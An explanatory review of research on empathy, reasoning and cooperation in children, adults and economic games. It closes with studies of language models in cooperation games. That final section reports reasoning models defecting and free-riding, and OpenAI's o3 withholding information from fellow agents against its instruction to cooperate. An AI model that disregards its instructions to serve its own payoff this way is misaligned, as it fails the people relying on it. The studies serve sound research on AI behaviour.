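Children who understand other minds better tend to be a little kinder. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found a correlation of 0.19 between understanding minds and prosocial behaviour. If both follow bell curves, a child who is above average at understanding minds has about a 56% chance of also being above average in kindness. The correlation doesn't establish that understanding causes kindness, because something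 else, such as talking about feelings at home, might improve both.

Some children use the same skill to bully. Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999) used stories to test how well 193 children aged 7 to 10 could work out what characters thought and felt. Ringleader bullies did better than their followers, the victims and the children who defended victims. This makes sense, since a ringleader has to know which insult will hurt and who will join in. Later studies haven't always found an advantage, but even a bully of average skill who understands exactly how a victim feels and carries on is a problem for the claim that understanding other people makes us kinder.

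Research on psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, shows more starkly that people can understand others without caring about them. James Blair and his colleagues found in 1996 that psychopathic prisoners did no worse than other prisoners on stories that required them to infer what people were thinking. In 1997 they showed pictures to 18 psychopathic men and 18 others while measuring how much their skin sweated, a sign of emotional arousal. The psychopathic men reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but just as much to threatening pictures, so they could evidently be frightened.

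Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) found that male prisoners with more psychopathic traits were less likely to take another person's perspective automatically, although they could do it on purpose. Meffert and colleagues (2013) found something similar with shared feelings. When psychopathic offenders watched videos of people hurting or caressing each other's hands, their brains showed weaker signs of sharing the experience than other people's did. The difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the videos felt. Psychopathy may therefore involve a lack of motivation to empathise as much as a lack of ability, and people who have the ability still need a reason to use it when nobody asks them to.

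At the other extreme are people who make large sacrifices to help strangers. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, 119 members of the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence to try to do the most good, and 176 people from the general population. The organ donors tended to be unusually empathic, and the effective altruists unusually good at reasoning. On average, the effective altruists reported giving away 15.5% of their income and the organ donors 10.5%.

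Empathy and reasoning each predicted more impartial giving, and people high in both were often the most impartial. This counts against the popular idea that empathy always makes people favour those close to them. But the researchers measured empathy and reasoning in people who had already made unusual choices, so the study can't show that teaching ordinary people to reason better would make them more generous.

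Batson thinks that empathic concern requires both seeing that someone is in need and valuing their welfare. On this view, a bully may see a victim's distress but doesn't value the victim's welfare. It would also explain why a student's attitude to a rival matters so much. If Batson is right, understanding brings out concern that is already there, so a wider view helps only agents that already care. His experiment with Elaine suggests that new information might add concern by making someone seem similar. But the women it worked on were presumably already disposed to care about people like themselves.

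### One victim or many

Empathy for one person can harm others. Batson, Klein, Highberger and Shaw (1995) played participants an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old described as terminally ill, and gave them the chance to move her up a waiting list for a drug that would make her life more comfortable. Other children were ahead of her because they had greater need or had waited longer. Of the participants who had tried to stay objective during the interview, 33% moved her up, compared with 73% of those who had imagined how she felt. *Empathy-induced altruism* (Batson and Ahmad, 2009) points out that this kind of altruism can threaten the common good more than selfishness does.

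The obvious remedy is to get people to think about everyone affected, but this may just make them less generous. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at an American university $5 each for filling in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and short description of one hungry girl. Others had statistics about hunger in Africa. Half of the participants also read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The average donations were:

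| What the letter described | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| One girl | $2.83 | $1.17 + $0.19 = $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

With the lesson, the girl received $1.36, which the table splits into the $1.17 that the statistics drew without the lesson and the remaining 19 cents. Donations in response to the statistics hardly changed. The participants became more consistent by caring less about the girl, and total giving fell. Their reported feelings didn't differ significantly between the letters, although sympathy is the natural explanation for the girl's original advantage. Feelings predicted donations better among participants who read about the girl without the lesson.

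The effect may not be real. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), and records it as a failure. They found no sign that people give more to one identified victim. They estimated that the difference between the letters explained none of the variation in donations, with an upper bound of about 0.3%. However, they asked about imaginary donations, whereas Small and colleagues' participants gave up real money. Lee and Feeley found only a very weak effect, a correlation of 0.05, in a 2016 meta-analysis.

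Maier and his colleagues suggest that people are insensitive to the number of victims. Giving the same amount in both cases isn't necessarily a mistake, because $5 buys the same amount of food whichever letter a donor reads. A better test varies how many victims the money would save. In a survey in the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Under the choice rule, anyone who gives each bird the same positive weight should value saving 200,000 a hundred times as much as saving 2,000. The respondents evidently didn't add up the birds this way, so telling them about more birds barely changed what they would pay.

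### What students ate after an ethics class

Moral arguments might do better than numbers. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. The students read an article, could watch a related video and had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the class.

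Among students who had studied meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% among the others. These purchase data are unusually good evidence, because they come from a controlled experiment and don't depend on what the students said about their diets. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

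The class changed about one meat purchase in seven, and most of the students weren't persuaded. The receipts also don't show how much of the change came from the moral argument, the facts about farming, or the influence of classmates. In a follow-up with 730 students, everyone read the article and half also watched a video with footage of factory farms. The footage made no detectable difference to their opinions, so seeing the animals suffer may not have been what mattered.

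The article they read was James Rachels's "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism". Rachels starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which he expects any decent person to accept already. He then argues that the pleasure of eating meat isn't a good enough reason for what happens on factory farms. An argument like this gives people who already dislike cruelty a reason to eat differently, but it would give little reason to someone who didn't mind cruelty.

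Years of studying ethics don't seem to make people behave much better. In a survey by Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), 60% of ethics professors rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists didn't behave clearly better on this or any other issue in the survey. Ethicists may have got used to the arguments, or the subject may attract people who need moral guidance.

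### The expanding circle

A few weeks of receipts may be too short a test. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning has widened human concern over thousands of years. Evolution gave people some concern for relatives and for those who might return a favour. But people who have to justify their conduct to their group can't just say "because it benefits me". They need a reason others could accept, and the same reason often applies to people outside the group. Singer compares starting to reason this way to stepping onto an escalator without knowing how far up it goes.

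In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker describes a long decline in violence. Homicide in Western Europe fell from a few dozen per 100,000 people a year in the Middle Ages to about one, and many countries abolished slavery and judicial torture. Pinker attributes this partly to literacy and better abstract reasoning, which made it easier to see the world from other people's positions. He also credits stronger governments, trade and the growing influence of women.

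These other causes could change behaviour without changing how much people care about others. Trade gives people a material reason not to kill strangers, and wealth makes generosity easier to afford. Henrich and colleagues (2010) found that people in small societies who bought more of their food in markets offered strangers fairer shares in economic games. These people may have learned to care about strangers, or they may only have learned habits that benefit them in a market.

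People who suffer under an arrangement can also make it too difficult to maintain. Enslaved people in Haiti began a revolution in 1791 and won independence by 1804. A large rebellion broke out in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before the British Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Many of those owners had lived alongside enslaved people all their lives and knew a great deal about their suffering.

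However, self-interest can't easily explain everything Britain did. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated that its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. This is a good example for Singer and Pinker, because Britain paid heavily to help people who could give it little in return. But Kaufmann and Pape attribute the campaign mainly to religious reformers who wanted to cleanse their own society of sin and who held the balance of power in Parliament. Those reformers had to believe that enslaved Africans counted morally, but it is less clear that they reached that belief by reasoning about impartiality.

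Concern has also narrowed. Germany had some of the best universities in the world when the Nazis stripped Jews of citizenship in 1935, and eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise their murder had doctorates. In "The Narrowing Circle", the writer Gwern Branwen argues that modern people have also largely dropped gods and dead ancestors from their moral concern. Singer could reply that gods don't exist and the dead can't suffer, so leaving them out is a correction. That seems fair, but it means better understanding can remove beings from the circle as well as add them. Consistency doesn't require expansion either, because someone who notices that they treat two groups differently for no good reason can treat the better-off group worse, much as the donors in Small and colleagues' study did with the girl.

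Animals are a useful test of Singer's argument because they can't trade, vote or organise a revolt. Some laws have still improved their lives, such as the European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens, which took effect in 2012. But people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, around ten times as many as in the early 1960s, even though they know far more about how animals feel. Many people seem to care enough about the animals to pay slightly more for eggs, but not to stop eating chicken.

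## Do more intelligent, patient or reflective people cooperate more?

More intelligent people cooperate more when they play the same partner many times and benefit from cooperating. When the benefit is less clear, the difference mostly disappears, so they probably cooperate more because they play the game better, not because they care more about their partner. Patience has a weaker link to generosity, and thinking longer before a single decision seems to make people neither kinder nor more selfish.

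### Students sorted by intelligence

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016; final version 2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos had University of Warwick students come to the laboratory on two days. On the first day, the students took Raven's test, in which people complete visual patterns. On the second day, higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions, and almost none of them guessed why. Each student played a series of repeated games, with a new anonymous partner for each game.

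In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. The higher and lower scorers cooperated about equally often in the first five games. The higher scorers then learned to cooperate in 80–90% of rounds, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40%.

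The gap depended on the game:

| Game | Chance of another round | Immediate gain from breaking a cooperative arrangement | Did higher scorers do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 75% | 2 points | Yes, they cooperated about twice as often |
| Battle of the Sexes with Compromise | 75% | 4 points | Yes, they compromised more often |
| Stag Hunt | 75% | None | No |
| Battle of the Sexes | 75% | None | Hardly, though they took turns more often |
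| Prisoner's dilemma | 50% | 2 points | No, apart from one unusual session |

In the Stag Hunt, a player who chooses the hare always gets 25, while two players who both choose the stag get 48 each. Once both choose the stag, neither gains by switching. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players earn points only if they choose different actions. One then gets 48 and the other 25, so the fair solution is to take turns getting the 48. In the version with a compromise, they can also earn 48 each, but a player who breaks the compromise gets 52.

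The higher scorers therefore did better where players had to resist a small immediate gain to protect a larger later one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. Defecting earns 2 extra points in that round. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the player who defected first earns 23 fewer points in every later round, or about 69 fewer over the three rounds that remain on average.

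Proto and colleagues count these defections as errors by people who knew the rule but failed to apply it. Some may have been deliberate. A defection also leaves the partner 36 points worse off, so even in a single round a player with a concern weight above about 0.06 would rather keep cooperating with a cooperator. Perhaps the lower scorers cared less about their partners, but that difference should probably also have appeared in their opening moves and when the chance of another round fell to 50%, and it didn't appear in either case. When the experimenters asked some of the students about their motives, the two groups were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

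Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, showed nearly the opposite pattern to intelligence. Groups of more agreeable students cooperated about 10 percentage points more at the start, but the less agreeable groups largely caught up. It seems that concern for others affected how much people cooperated at first, while intelligence affected what they learned from playing.

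### Smarter players with weaker partners

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, repeated the 75% version of the prisoner's dilemma with 214 people in Heidelberg. They sorted about half by test score and mixed the rest, as people of different abilities mix in everyday life. Again, intelligence didn't predict whether someone cooperated in the first round.

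Over the first 20 games, people in the lower-scoring sessions cooperated about 22% less often than people in the mixed sessions, and people in the higher-scoring sessions cooperated about 10% more often. Lower scorers learned to cooperate faster and earned more when some of their partners were higher scorers, but the higher scorers earned less than they did among themselves.

Higher scorers who were mixed with lower scorers were also less forgiving than those who played only each other. If a partner defected while they were cooperating, they were less likely to cooperate in the next round. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes lose track of their own strategy or choose the wrong action by accident. Forgiveness earns less as these errors become more common, so a player who wants to earn as much as possible should become harsher. A player who cared about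 the partner might instead have made allowances for mistakes.

Information about the partner can also reduce cooperation. In Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues' *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players learned about each other's intelligence. The more intelligent players had less trust in partners they knew were less able. In one version of the Battle of the Sexes, they tried to force the outcome they liked best. In both games, they used the extra information about their partners to protect or advance their own interests.

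### Patience

In a repeated game, cooperation is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is high enough, so patient people should cooperate more. Patience should make no difference in a single round with a stranger. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found this pattern among Brazilian fishermen in 2011. They measured patience by offering the fishermen a choice between rewards now and larger rewards later. The more patient fishermen exploited their shared fishing grounds less in daily life, but they didn't contribute more in a public goods game that had no future consequences.

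Fishermen who contributed more in the public goods game also fished less heavily. Patience and willingness to cooperate therefore seem to be separate reasons for restraint, as the choice rule would predict. A patient fisherman may leave the young fish alone because he wants to catch them himself next year.

Across larger populations, the link between patience and generosity is weak. In 2018, Armin Falk and his colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.1 between patience and altruism in a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries. This means that differences in patience account for only about 1% of the variation in altruism.

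Even if patient people give more, patience may not be what makes them generous. People who can't pay this month's rent have good reason to take money now and to give less away. Someone who grew up among people who kept their promises may find it easier both to wait for a reward and to trust a partner. Patient people also tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so intelligence may explain part of the link. These explanations are hard to rule out because, although experimenters can change how likely a game is to continue, they can't easily make a randomly chosen group of people more patient.

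### Ten seconds to decide

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued in 2012 that people give spontaneously and become more selfish when they reflect. They reasoned that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and have reputations to protect, so many develop a habit of cooperating. In a single anonymous game, the habit is a mistake for anyone who wants to earn as much as possible, and people can see this with a little thought. Some researchers have since reported a similar pattern in language models.

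One of their experiments was a public goods game for four players, who each received $4 and got back half of what they contributed. Some had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Among the people who followed these instructions, those who decided quickly contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money than those who waited.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. With everyone included, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is practically no difference. In the original data, the same calculation shows people under time pressure contributing 8.6 points more.

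When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded everyone who had broken the time limits, a difference of about 10 points in favour of quick decisions reappeared. The difference probably came from who remained in each group, since about 66% of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too early.

Suppose half of all people decide quickly and contribute 60% of their money, the other half decide slowly and contribute 40%, and time limits change nobody's decision. Nearly everyone can wait 10 seconds, so the people who have to wait contribute 50% on average. Under time pressure, the slow half misses the deadline. If the researchers drop them, the rest contribute 60% on average, and the deadline wrongly appears to raise contributions by 10 percentage points.

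Because so many people missed the deadline, the replication was a weak test of how people behave when they hurry. Researchers have also encouraged intuition in other ways, such as giving people a distracting task. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies found that intuition increased cooperation in games where selfishness always pays. But in a later pool of about 80 experiments, including the replication, the average effect was only about 2 percentage points. Most of that came from six experiments in which researchers told people to rely on emotion over reason. Without those six, the effect was about 1 point and could easily have been due to chance.

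An instruction to follow emotion may suggest to people that they should be kind, much as the compassion prompts did to GPT-4o, so experiments that use one are poor evidence about reflection itself. Results for altruism are similar. *Altruism, fast and slow* combined 22 experiments with more than 12,000 people and found that promoting intuition had an average effect very close to zero.

These averages could hide opposite effects on different people. So far, though, there is little evidence that reflection makes people selfish, and none that it makes them kinder. Ten more seconds of thought may help people work out what they could lose by contributing, but it apparently does little to change how much weight they give the other players.

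### Leaving something for the next group

Future generations can't reward anyone alive today, so how people treat them is a good test of concern for others. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game built around this problem. Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. Each generation has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

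A selfish player takes 20 units, however far ahead they look, because nothing that happens to later generations affects them. A player with some concern for later generations might take only 10. Suppose one player's choice decides whether the pool survives, and later generations would look after it. Taking the extra 10 units then destroys 50 units for each later generation. If the game has an 80% chance of continuing after each generation, there will be four more generations on average, so the expected loss is 200 units. A player who values later players' units more than 5% as much as their own would leave the 10 units in the pool.

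Most players (68%) showed restraint, taking 10 units or fewer. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full. Two were still full by the third generation, and none by the fourth. In most groups, a minority of players had exhausted the pool by taking large amounts.

In another version, each player voted on how much to take and everyone received the median vote, meaning the middle one of the five. All 20 pools then survived for as long as the game went on. The change is easier to understand with some simplified arithmetic. Suppose cooperators take or vote for exactly 10, defectors take or vote for 20, and each group is a random mixture:

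| How the group decides | Cooperators among all players | Cooperators needed in a group | Chance that the pool survives one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 68% | 5 of 5 | About 15% |
| Median vote | 68% | 3 of 5 | About 81% |
| Median vote | 88% | 3 of 5 | About 99% |

The middle row shows how much the voting rule would help if nobody's behaviour changed. The last row uses the actual share of cooperators under voting, which rose to 88%. Hauser and colleagues think voting reassured people who were willing to make a sacrifice but feared that someone else would waste it. This fear is reasonable, because a player who takes 10 while a neighbour depletes the pool has given up 10 units for nothing.

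Voting lost most of its benefit when only three of the five players voted and had to follow the result, while the other two could take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three.

All the players knew what overuse would do to the next generation. Voting saved the pool because it let the majority control the minority and changed what players expected of each other. This worked only because most players already cared enough to vote for restraint, since five selfish players who understood the game perfectly would have voted to take everything.

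In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50% chance of passing the resource on to themselves in the next generation, and so a selfish reason for restraint. These players cooperated more than players without this stake, except when they also heard recordings of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suggest that the voices made the group seem larger, and so made a player's own chance of benefiting seem smaller.

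The extra cooperation in that experiment is the same kind that a high continuation probability produces in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It benefits the person who cooperates, and would probably disappear if that person no longer had a stake. The players in Hauser's game who held back had no stake. They may have been following a habit of fairness or trying to look decent, but they gave up units that no later player could return.

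### Someone to speak for the future

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tried to help future generations by giving them a spokesperson. They divided 180 Japanese students into groups of three, which took turns in chains of five. Each group had up to 10 minutes to agree on option A or B. For the first group, A paid 3,600 yen and B paid 2,700. Choosing A reduced the amounts available to every later group by 900 yen, while B left them unchanged.

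In some chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, but still received a share of their own group's earnings. Groups with such a member, whom the researchers call an imaginary future generation, chose the sustainable option 21 times out of 35 (60%), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28%) for groups without one.

The spokesperson seems to have influenced the others too. By the end of the discussion, 70% of the spokespeople and 54% of the people negotiating with them favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in the ordinary groups.

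All the students had seen the full set of payoffs, so the spokesperson didn't tell them about any consequences they couldn't already have known. The spokesperson may have made those consequences harder to ignore, or made it embarrassing to choose A in front of someone defending the people who would receive less as a result. The students may also have guessed what the professors running the experiment wanted, as Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge. The 60 groups weren't fully independent, because each could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen.

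A questionnaire classified some of the students as prosocial, meaning that they preferred outcomes that were good for both sides or equal. These are the groups that chose the sustainable option:

| Members of the group | Without a spokesperson | With a spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| All three prosocial | 7 of 16 | 8 of 14 |
| Two or fewer prosocial | 0 of 9 | 13 of 21 |

The spokesperson made the most difference in groups where fewer members already seemed concerned about others. This is weak evidence against the view that a wider perspective helps only people who already care. The numbers are small, and the students filled in the questionnaire after the discussion, which may have affected their answers. A group with two prosocial members also still has plenty of concern for a spokesperson to appeal to.

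One person can represent both the present and the future generation. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) used a version of the game with one player per generation. Some players first imagined being in the next generation and said what they would ask of the present one, then made their choice from their own position. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* that this made players 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

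Japanese towns have tried the method in real planning. In Yahaba, some residents represented future generations while others represented the present. *Future Design*, an article from the Japan Economic Foundation, reports that six months later, those who had represented the future said they had been able to reconcile the interests of both. Their answers are encouraging, but they don't show how much present residents would give up for future generations.

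Kuo and colleagues tested the idea on national policy in a survey of 950 people in Taiwan. About half imagined taking a time machine to 2050 and wrote about the scenery, the air and people's lives there. They then imagined returning as representatives of future generations and compared four carbon taxes with a policy without one. Both groups saw the same forecasts of emissions, incomes and electricity bills. The people who had imagined 2050 were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to prefer each tax to no tax.

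The increase was just as large for the tax that offered no rebates or cuts in other taxes, so the prospect of getting the money back can't easily explain it. But everyone in the survey received the same small voucher whatever they chose, and their choices didn't raise their electricity bills. The instructions also reminded only the time travellers that present emissions affect the future climate, which may have suggested the expected answer to them.

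Other results are less consistent. Kuo and colleagues describe a study in Bangladesh in which imaginary future generations had a clear effect on rural residents but little on people in cities. In another experiment, the exercise didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

Cooperation with future generations also depends on who the future people are. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two preregistered studies of the intergenerational dilemma, with more than 3,000 participants in total. One used groups created by the experimenters, and the other used Japanese and Chinese nationality. In both, people made more sustainable choices when the benefits would go to future members of their own group, and more selfish ones when the benefits would go to outsiders. They also felt more responsible for their own group's future.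 These differences appeared even though future insiders and outsiders were equally distant in time and equally unable to return the favour.

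## Do language models cooperate more when they reason more?

Language models do not reliably cooperate more when they reason more. In the best-known tests, from 2025, they usually became less cooperative when they reasoned at length before choosing. In newer comparisons, turning reasoning on or off makes little difference to how often a model cooperates, and the company that trained it matters much more. But newer reasoning models are better at identifying when cooperation is advantageous.

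### From 96% to 33%

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from the 2012 human study that compared quick and slow decisions. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play one round of a four-player public goods game in which contributions to the pot were doubled. Each player had 100 points and had to contribute all or none.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then had it write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. With five or six steps, its cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in only 33% of trials.

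They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same company, again with 100 trials per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could give up 100 points so that the partner received 200. In the dictator game, the model had 100 points to divide.

| Models (without reasoning → with reasoning) | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game | Average gift in dictator game |
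|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 (DeepSeek) | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 |

Every figure is lower with reasoning, but the size of the drop varies widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas after reasoning at length, while DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 without reasoning. Something else about how companies train their models must therefore explain much of the difference between models.

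### More consequences, or just a better sum?

The prompt for the public goods game already specified the players and how each choice would affect everyone's points, so more reasoning couldn't reveal anyone else who was affected. At most, it could make the model take more notice of the players in the prompt.

Li and Shirado describe one trial in which GPT-4o broke the problem into five steps. It clarified the objective, worked out the consequences of cooperating and then of defecting, compared the outcomes, and finally considered the uncertainty and ensured its self-interest. The prompts gave no goal, and GPT-4o supplied a selfish one while reasoning. In terms of the choice rule, the extra steps seem to have lowered the concern weights instead of adding gains and losses to the sum.

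The dictator game supports this reading because players have almost nothing to work out. Each point they give away is one less for them and one more for their partner. The reasoning models still gave less in all four families. GPT-4o split the points evenly in 99% of trials, which looks like a habit of fairness, and reasoning may weaken that habit. Reasoning didn't make the models completely selfish, though, since o1 kept all 100 points in only 16% of trials.

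In another test, GPT-4o gave an answer and then received the instruction "Consider the outcomes and respond again." Its cooperation fell by 57.7%. This instruction is closer than chain of thought to asking for a wider view, so the result counts against the idea that considering consequences is enough to make a model more prosocial. However, a request to answer again may also imply that the first answer was wrong. Since GPT-4o nearly always cooperated at first, switching answers for that reason would also lower its cooperation. A control group that began by defecting would help separate the two explanations.

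Reasoning didn't make the models particularly good at pursuing their own long-term interest either. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1s earned less. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. The models didn't know how many rounds there would be, so o1 may have treated each one as the last. Even so, a player who cared only about points would have been much better off in a group of GPT-4os than in a group of o1s.

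### Groups that could punish free-riders

Perhaps reasoning models would cooperate if they could protect themselves from exploitation. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with seven copies of the same model over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed members to spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each agent then decided how many of 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally.

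If all seven join the same group, a contributor gets back about 0.23 of each token it contributes. An agent that expects no rewards or punishments should therefore contribute only if its concern weight is above about 0.56. But a punishment cost the punisher 1 token and its target 3, so the threat of punishment could make contributing worthwhile for a selfish agent too.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share giving 5 tokens or fewer |
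|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The four ordinary models all contributed more than the reasoning models. But o3-mini, the only model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran with different amounts of reasoning, contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. They ran the high setting only once, so this is weak evidence, but it is still a fairer comparison than one between models that differ in many other ways. The extra contributions didn't benefit the group much. At the high setting, each agent earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished.

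The models' explanations differed too. OpenAI's o1-mini joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. Its explanation was that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so it would earn most by contributing nothing. Llama contributed almost everything, and its explanation was that this would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. It also cited possible rewards from the others, but without those rewards contributing lowered its payoff, because it got back much less than one token for each token it contributed. Similar mistakes may explain some of the generosity of ordinary models.

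### When helping is free

In all these games a cooperator gives something up, so a model that defects may simply have worked out correctly which choice earns it more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models in a setting where helping others required no sacrifice. Ten copies of a model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request information, send copies of what they had and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. An agent earned $10,000 for each task it submitted and nothing for sending information, but the instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

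When helping takes nothing from the sender, any concern for the recipient, however small, is enough to justify it. Even an indifferent agent should help if it follows its instructions. A simple script that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted tasks promptly completed about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of that number, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

Yadav and colleagues tested whether the models were unwilling to help or bad at the job. In one version, the system made all the requests automatically and the agents decided whether to answer them. In another, the system answered all requests automatically and the agents only had to ask for the right information and submit their tasks.

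| Model | Normal version | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

(Percentages of the script's output.)

The most natural interpretation is that o3 could do the job but wouldn't share information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared it readily but was poor at asking for it. The agents' notes to themselves fit this. o3 mentioned withholding information, bargaining or putting its own tasks first in 39% of its notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. It described one figure as "a great bargaining chip", although it could have shared the figure and still kept it.

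Unwillingness is probably only part of the explanation. When requests were automatic, o3 answered about 62% of them, and it submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all the information. A merely selfish agent would have submitted all of those tasks. More surprisingly, o3-mini did far worse with automatic requests than when it had to make its own, perhaps because the number of messages overwhelmed it.

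Yadav and colleagues then tried paying agents $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information they shared. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already sharing. For o3, a small appeal to self-interest worked where the instruction to cooperate had not. Explaining the best procedure, without any payment, also helped. It doubled GPT-5-mini's output, a larger increase than the bonus produced, so part of that model's problem may have been that it didn't understand what cooperation required.

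Models also tended to help the group more when they had less information about it. Seven of the eight completed more tasks when they couldn't see the other agents' revenues, though for two of them the gain was tiny. Yadav and colleagues suspect that comparing revenues had encouraged some models to compete. But the experiment also hid public announcements and the agents' own earlier notes, so hiding the revenues may not have caused the gains.

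Across the eight models, output had a correlation of only 0.16 with general capability, as measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. This is a weak test because, with so few models, the true relationship could be anything from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive. Still, more capable models are not always more helpful, since o3 did much worse than o3-mini. Both the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of the worst, o3, reason before they answer.

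### Newer models

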